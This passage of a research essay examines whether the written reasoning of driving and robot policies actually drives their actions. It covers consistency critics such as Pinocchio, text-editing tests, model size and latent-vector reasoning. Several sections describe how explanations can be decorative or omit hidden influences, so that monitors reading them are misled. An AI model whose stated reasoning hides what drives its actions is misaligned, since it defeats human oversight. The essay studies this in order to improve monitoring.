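If a policy's explanations caused its decisions, we might expect the two to improve together. Foutter and colleagues tested this with 200 samples from two versions of Alpamayo, one before and one after reinforcement learning. An annotator judged whether the explanations differed in substance and whether each fitted the scene. The researchers then checked which version's trajectory was closer to a human driver's.

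Reinforcement learning often improved the trajectory even when the explanation stayed the same or got worse. Sideways errors fell most reliably when the explanation had improved, so the two were connected, but only weakly.

Reasoning can still be faithful if the explanation doesn't change after training. A car may produce the text "slow down for the cyclist" both before and after training, and learn only to brake more smoothly. Cases in which the explanation got worse and the trajectory got better are more informative, because the improvement must have come from something other than better text. However, splitting 200 samples into several categories leaves few in each. Nobody edited the explanations either, so the evaluation can't show how much any one trajectory depended on its text.

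### What a consistency check can prove

In Foutter and colleagues' ideal, as described earlier, the scene can affect the action only through the text. Their own policy writes a description of the scene (*z₁*), a justification (*z₂*) and an action label (*z₃*), then outputs a trajectory (*a*). For this policy, the strict condition is

π(a, z | o) = p(z₁ | o) × p(z₂ | z₁) × p(z₃ | z₂) × p(a | z₃)

Suppose a fallen tree blocks the road. The policy describes the tree and the clear lane beside it, explains that moving over would avoid the tree, and writes "change lane left". If someone changes this label to "keep lane", a strictly faithful car must drive toward the tree, because the camera input can affect the trajectory only through the label.

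Testing the condition requires overwriting the text, which Foutter and colleagues consider impractical as a training goal. They instead check whether five pairs are consistent:

- the image and the scene description
- the scene description and the justification
- the justification and the action label
- the action label and the trajectory
- the justification and the trajectory

Each check scores 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and multiplying the scores gives 1 only if all five pass.

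The proof sketch assumes a judge that never makes mistakes. If a policy meets the strict condition, each part comes only from the part before it, so each should fit what came before and all five checks should pass. But a policy can also pass all five checks without meeting the condition. For example, a driving policy could compute its trajectory directly from the image and generate a description, justification and label to match. All five checks would pass, but overwriting the label would not change the trajectory.

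Even the first half of the argument needs a further assumption, that the policy uses words the way its readers do. A policy that always swaps left and right could read "turn left", ignore the cameras and turn right. Its trajectory would depend entirely on the text, but any ordinary judge would mark the two as inconsistent. A mismatch is therefore good evidence that the text misdescribes the action, but weaker evidence that the text had no influence.

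Mayumu and colleagues propose a different condition for perfect faithfulness, in which the text (*R*) gives almost no information about the trajectory (*T*) to someone who already knows the scene (*X*):

I(R; T | X) ≈ 0

A policy whose text has no effect can easily satisfy this condition. Suppose instead that a car that can pass an obstacle on either side writes "pass left" or "pass right" with equal probability, then does what it wrote. Its text provides one bit of information about the trajectory, so it fails the condition, even though the text determines which way the car goes.

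### Training with the Pinocchio critic

Foutter and colleagues used the five checks to train a driving policy. Gemini 3.1 Pro labelled 40,000 examples as consistent or inconsistent on each check, and on a smaller sample its labels matched the majority label of four human annotators 87% to 95% of the time. The researchers then trained Pinocchio, a four-billion-parameter model, to predict these labels. During reinforcement learning, the policy received rewards for accurate trajectories and for text that Pinocchio classified as consistent.

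They compared it with other versions of the policy on about 20,000 scenes from Germany, after training on scenes from the United States.

| Training | Trajectory error | Description fits image | Trajectory fits action label | Overall consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 6.12 m | 48.0% | 60.1% | 27.7% |
| Reward for trajectory only | 4.17 m | 51.7% | 73.6% | 43.4% |
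| Reward for matching expert reasoning | 4.28 m | 76.9% | 78.3% | 57.5% |
| Reward from Pinocchio | 4.32 m | 69.2% | 82.5% | 61.4% |

The paper reports these results as faithfulness gains of 4% and 18%, but they are gains of 3.9 percentage points over the policy that learned to match expert reasoning and 18.0 points over the policy rewarded only for its trajectory. Pinocchio improved the match between text and trajectory the most, but was worse than the expert-reasoning reward at making descriptions fit the image.

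Gemini supplied Pinocchio's training labels and also scored the final results, so part of the gain may come from learning what Gemini scores highly. The scores also measure only whether the explanation matches the action. Overwriting the trained policy's action label would show whether training had made its trajectory depend more on the text.

For a harder test, the researchers used Gemini to add hazards such as fires and falling cyclists to images of 66 scenes. They report that the Pinocchio-trained policy recognised the hazard in its text and responded for that reason in 7.6% of scenes, compared with 4.6% for Alpamayo 1.5, and describe it as 1.6 times as responsive. The percentages correspond to about five scenes and three, a difference that could easily be chance.

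Scored separately, the Pinocchio-trained policy's trajectory was a proper response to the hazard in 31.8% of scenes, or about 21, and its text was in 18.2%, or about 12. Both were proper responses and fitted together in only about five scenes. In roughly 16 scenes, the car seems to have reacted sensibly to a hazard without an explanation that accounted for it. The numbers are rough because the images were artificial and Gemini judged the responses, but a monitor relying on text would miss this kind of omission.

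### A robot that passes too close to someone

A hypothetical robot delivers linen in a hospital. It writes, "The lift is at the end of the corridor. A bed blocks the right side, so keep left." It keeps left and passes 20 cm from a nurse, although it usually leaves people a metre of space.

The text matches the route. Suppose an evaluator has also changed "left" to "right" in the text in a similar corridor, and the robot went right. The route plan then does affect which way the robot goes. But the text doesn't mention the nurse or explain why the robot left such a small gap. The robot may need its text to find the lift, but not to decide how much room to leave.

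The cameras may have failed to detect the nurse. Or the robot may have learned from recordings in which staff stepped aside and visitors didn't, so it now leaves less room for anyone in uniform. The first problem calls for better perception and the second for different training data, but the robot's written explanation is the same in both cases.

An evaluator can test whether something other than the text affects the robot's action by keeping the text fixed and changing who is standing in the corridor. If the robot leaves a metre for a visitor in ordinary clothes and 20 cm for the same person in a uniform, clothing affects the gap through a path that bypasses the text. The evaluator can then let the robot write new text each time. If it writes the same route in both cases, a monitor reading the text would not detect the difference.

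| What the monitor knows | What it may infer | What it may not infer |
|---|---|---|
| The robot followed its written route | The text described the route correctly this time | The text caused the robot to take that route |
| Editing the route redirected the robot | Correcting the route will probably work in similar corridors | Adding "leave more room" would widen the gap |
| The text doesn't mention the nurse | The text doesn't explain the small gap | The robot failed to detect her, or her presence had no effect |
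| The gap changes with clothing while the text stays fixed | Clothing affects the gap without passing through the text | Clothing is the only hidden influence |

Mayumu and colleagues recommend safety checks that don't rely on a driving policy's explanations, and the hospital robot needs such checks too. A distance sensor can stop the robot half a metre from the nurse whether or not its explanation mentions her.

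## How model size, training data and hidden reasoning change the answer

Most of the policies described so far have between one and ten billion parameters, and developers will probably build larger ones. Even if a policy needs its text now, a larger version might not. In Lanham and colleagues' tests, larger text models mostly relied less on their reasoning. No published robot study appears to run removal or editing tests on the same policy at several sizes, so we don't know whether this holds for robots.

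### Would a larger policy need its text less?

One reason to expect this is that a larger backbone (the vision-language model inside a policy) can usually do more in a single pass. It tends to have more layers and has often learned more about objects and instructions before it sees any robot data. Suppose a small policy can find the mug that doesn't match the others only after writing down the colour of each. A larger policy might find it in a single pass, without the text.

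But developers may also give larger policies harder tasks. In Xin's puzzle, larger models could do without text only when there were few swaps. A robot that no longer needs text to sort mugs might still need it for a sliding-block puzzle.

Robot policies could also still need text because robot data is scarce. A large backbone may be able to identify a mallet but have been trained on few recordings that connect mallets with movements. Generating "the mallet is on the left, move left" turns an unfamiliar request into a familiar movement. A larger backbone would probably generate such sentences more accurately, which could make the text more useful.

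These arguments concern whether the text is necessary. A larger model may also be better at following the text, which could make it more load-bearing as policies grow. Editing the text might then change a policy's actions more, even if removing it matters less.

### More training for a driving policy of the same size

The closest evidence compares amounts of training instead of model sizes. In *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?*, Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) took one driving model, built on a seven-billion-parameter language model, at three stages of its training. They taught each version to choose navigation commands, with and without written reasoning. The scores are F1, out of 100.

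| Training before the navigation task | Without reasoning | With reasoning | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connecting images with language | 63.7 | 68.9 | +5.2 |
| The above, plus general driving | 70.4 | 69.1 | −1.3 |
| The above, plus specific objects | 73.5 | 72.1 | −1.4 |

Reasoning helped the least-trained version and slightly hurt the other two. Lin and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps weaker models and can harm stronger ones. But the stronger versions had also been trained on more driving, so the experiment can't separate the effect of general ability from that of familiarity with driving. The ERVLA study tested different backbones and found a pattern closer to the opposite, with reasoning chains helping one of the strongest and hurting one of the weakest.

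Lin and colleagues also edited the reasoning text of the most-trained version. Its score fell from 72.1 to 11.8 when they replaced the text with reasoning that didn't fit the scene, and to 16.8 when they kept the policy's own text but randomly reversed its directions. Wrong reasoning almost always misled this version, even though it did slightly better without reasoning.

The same edits had much less effect on a separate task, planning a path to a target. The average error rose from 1.83 m to 2.00 m with the mismatched text and to 1.88 m with the reversed directions. A navigation command may do little more than repeat a direction in the text, whereas a path needs details that the text leaves out.

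### CoTinyVLA and its plan

*CoTinyVLA* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested a policy with only 0.9 billion parameters. A 35-billion-parameter model wrote the reasoning in the policy's training data. The policy learned to write a plan at the start of each run, then a short status report before each set of eight movements. The report contains the current step of the plan, the state of the gripper and the next action.

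The researchers changed this text during 40 simulated runs, 20 from LIBERO-Spatial and 20 from LIBERO-Goal. The unedited policy succeeded in all 40.

| Change to the text | LIBERO-Spatial | LIBERO-Goal | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Plan emptied | 80% | 40% | 60% |
| Plan for a different task | 75% | 35% | 55% |
| All reasoning removed | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The plan affected what the robot did, and it mattered more on LIBERO-Goal. The same was true of DeepThinkVLA's object names. But with a plan for the wrong task, the robot succeeded in 22 of 40 runs, so it must also have used the instruction or the images.

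The 0% result is harder to interpret. Lee and colleagues point out that removing all the text also changed the position from which the action stage reads its input, which could have disabled the policy for reasons unrelated to the text's content. Emptying the plan may also have disrupted the status reports, which refer to the plan's numbered steps. On LIBERO-Spatial, the reported step moved backwards in 13.0% of reports with an empty plan, compared with 0.8% normally.

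These tests don't show that a model this small needs reasoning. When the researchers trained a version without reasoning, its success on the Spatial part of LIBERO-Plus fell only from 87.6% to 84.2%. The largest loss, 10.8 percentage points, came when the robot started in an unfamiliar position. Training seems to have made the policy depend on a plan it could largely have done without, at least on these tasks. The researchers didn't repeat the comparison on LIBERO-Goal, where the plan mattered most.

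CoTinyVLA also shows that a policy's actions can come to depend on its written reasoning through imitation alone, without reinforcement learning. Yin and colleagues may still be right that imitation can't guarantee this dependence, however good the training data.

### Why one small model can't show a trend

The result of comparing CoTinyVLA with a larger policy would depend on which policy we chose, so we couldn't safely attribute the difference to size.

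| Policy | Parameters | Tasks | Loss when text is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoTinyVLA | 0.9 billion | LIBERO-Spatial and LIBERO-Goal | 40 pp, with only the plan emptied |
| MiniVLA with reasoning dropout | About 1 billion | LIBERO-90 | About 0 |
| DeepThinkVLA | 2.9 billion | Four LIBERO suites | 0.5 pp |
| OpenVLA trained on reasoning | 7 billion | Real robot, Bridge | 17.1 pp |

Comparing CoTinyVLA with DeepThinkVLA suggests that larger policies depend less on their text, but comparing MiniVLA with OpenVLA suggests the opposite. CoTinyVLA and MiniVLA are almost the same size and give very different results, perhaps because only MiniVLA's training included acting without text. The tasks and the ways of removing the text also differ. Lee and colleagues tested a single trained model, so another training run of the same design might produce a model that depends more or less on its plan.

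Parameter count is also a rough measure of ability. CoTinyVLA beat every seven-billion-parameter policy in its comparison on all four LIBERO-Plus suites.

### Separating size from familiarity

A canteen robot that has put the same blue tray on the same rack thousands of times probably doesn't need to write out its reasoning, even if its network is small. A much larger policy might still benefit from doing so the first time someone asks it to separate the trays that held nuts.

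Chen and colleagues used MiniVLA for LIBERO-90 and the much larger OpenVLA for the more varied Bridge tasks, so their comparison doesn't separate the effect of model size from that of training data.

Lin and colleagues partly fill this gap by training OpenVLA on LIBERO-90. It succeeded in 67.1% of attempts when it wrote its reasoning before acting, and 69.2% when it acted first and explained afterwards. An explanation written after an action can't have influenced that action, so OpenVLA didn't need to write first on these tasks. On Bridge, a policy built on OpenVLA did much worse without its written reasoning. Both policies are based on OpenVLA, so size can't explain the difference. The variety of the tasks might, but the training methods also differed, and only the Bridge tests used a real robot.

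A cleaner test would keep the same model and the same total of 10,000 recordings, and vary only the number of tasks. One copy could train on 50 tasks with 200 recordings each, and another on 1,000 tasks with 10 recordings each. If the first copy's performance drops much less when its reasoning text is removed, repetition probably allowed it to absorb the reasoning.

Larger models may also memorise repetitive tasks more easily. Researchers who studied the effect of size using only LIBERO could find that text becomes less necessary as models grow, and mistake better memory for better reasoning.

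### Fast-ThinkAct: a hidden plan with optional words

Some policies reason in internal vectors, which are lists of numbers that the network passes to itself, instead of in text. Huang, Man and colleagues (2026), in *Fast-ThinkAct*, describe a three-billion-parameter model that replaces about 250 tokens of text with six vectors. It works as follows:

1. A teacher model learns by reinforcement learning to write reasoning in words. It writes several chains for each problem, and training keeps the ones with the highest and lowest rewards.
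2. A student model produces six vectors for the same problem. A small language model, the verbalizer, learns to turn them into the better chain.
3. The researchers then freeze the verbalizer and adjust the student, so that its vectors favour the better chain over the worse one.
4. The student also learns to predict five points on the gripper's path through the image, using five extra "spatial tokens" that come after the vectors.
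5. A separate action model reads the stored results for these spatial tokens and produces the movements. The verbalizer can stay off.

In step 3, let *G* be how much the vectors raise the log probability of the better chain, and *B* how much they raise that of the worse one. The training loss is

loss = −log σ(0.1 × (G − B))

where σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as *G* rises above *B*, so the student learns to produce vectors from which the better chain is easy to recover. Nothing in this formula depends on how the arm moves.

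Fast-ThinkAct's main gain is speed. It takes 805 milliseconds per decision, compared with 5,674 for ThinkAct, an earlier policy of the same size that reasons in text. Its success rate on LIBERO is also higher, at 89.7% compared with 83.1%. Little of the increase in success rate seems to come from replacing words with vectors, because a version that used the new teacher's written reasoning reached 88.5%.

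The words and the movements both depend on the six vectors, but through separate routes. The spatial tokens can also use the image and the instruction directly, so the policy can bypass the vectors. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the verbalizer sometimes produces plausible but inaccurate descriptions, and note that this doesn't affect the robot's actions. The decoded words are therefore decorative by design, even if the vectors are necessary.

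The paper compares examples of decoded text with the teacher's text, but it reports no test of whether the words match what drives the arm. An evaluator could test this with an apple and a strawberry on the table, by recording the vectors when the instruction is "pick up the apple" and inserting them when the instruction is "pick up the strawberry". If the decoded words and the arm both switch to the apple, the vectors influence both. If only the words switch, a monitor that reads them would expect the wrong movement.

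Huang and colleagues also tested a seven-billion-parameter version, but only on answering questions, so those results don't show how model size affects robot control.

### Continuous Reasoning: vectors without words

Wu, Matsushima and Ota (2026), in *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action*, go further and never turn the vectors into text. They argue that a sentence such as "finish this subtask" covers too many movements to help much with the next one. Their policy builds on π0.5:

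1. It reads the images and the instruction and produces up to two "thought" vectors, one after the other.
2. An encoder compresses each thought into a code of 128 numbers. Training pushes these codes towards a standard bell-curve distribution, so that they share a common format.
3. A decoder expands the codes again, and the policy uses the result to produce 16 movements in four groups of four.
4. During training, a second copy of the network receives the same codes and has to predict the recorded movements from them. This copy's weights are a running average of the policy's own recent weights.

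Wu and colleagues argue that the last step keeps the thoughts from being decorative, because another model has to be able to use them. But the second copy also receives the images and the instruction, so it could predict the movements without relying much on the thoughts. It is also nearly the same network as the first, so its success wouldn't show that an independent model could use the codes.

On LIBERO-PRO, a version of LIBERO with changed objects, positions, wording and goals, average success rose from 58.0% for π0.5 to 64.0%. A model trained without thoughts reached 60.6%, so the thoughts account for at most 3.4 points of the gain. A model with thoughts but without the common format reached 59.2%, which is lower than the model without thoughts.

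The paper also reports relative gains over π0.5 of 40.4% and 26.3% on two real robots. The share of subtasks completed rose from about 49% to 69% on a two-armed robot and from about 59% to 75% on a mobile one. These trials didn't include a version without thoughts, and the paper doesn't compare speeds.

Since there are no decoded words, a monitor can only look for patterns in the vectors. In one run, someone threw a pair of socks from the robot's left to its right, and the vectors moved towards the pattern they usually had when the socks were on the right. This shows that the vectors tracked the scene. The researchers don't report changing the vectors while leaving the socks in place, which they would have needed to do to find out whether the vectors also steered the arm.

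### An experiment on three sizes

A direct test of the scale effect would use three backbones from one family, with perhaps 2, 8 and 32 billion parameters. Researchers would train each on the same recordings and chains, with reasoning dropout. Three training runs per size would show how much the results vary by chance.

The tasks should include familiar ones, new combinations of objects and instructions, and sliding-block puzzles. Each policy would then face two tests:

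- **Removal:** Run it with its text on and off, with a pause in place of the missing text.
- **Editing:** Change the target object in the text, but not in the instruction, to another object in the scene, and count how often the robot reaches for the new object. Runs with the original text reinserted would serve as a control.

The researchers would also have to account for larger policies failing less often. Suppose text raises a small policy's success rate from 60% to 80% and a large one's from 90% to 95%. The large policy gains only 5 points to the small one's 20, but the text prevents half of the failures in both cases. Reporting both the point gain and the share of failures prevented would keep readers from mistaking a high starting score for independence from the text.

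The experiment would need many runs, because comparing the losses at two sizes involves four success rates. With *n* independent runs per rate, the standard error of the comparison is at most 1/√n, or about 22 percentage points with 20 runs and 5 with 400. Even 400 runs would barely be enough to detect a 10-point change.

| What happens as the policy grows | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| Text prevents a smaller share of failures on all three kinds of task | A scale effect on necessity |
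| The share falls only on familiar tasks | Larger policies memorise more, but still need text elsewhere |
| The share falls on everything except the puzzles | Size replaces text only when the calculation is short |
| The share stays the same or rises on every kind of task | No scale effect of the expected kind over this range |

The editing results could show the opposite trend. If the largest policy did as well without text as with it, but reached for the edited object more often than the smallest policy did, its text would be less necessary but have more influence on its actions. Developers could then switch the text off without losing performance, but if they left it on, a wrong word would be more likely to send the arm to the wrong object.
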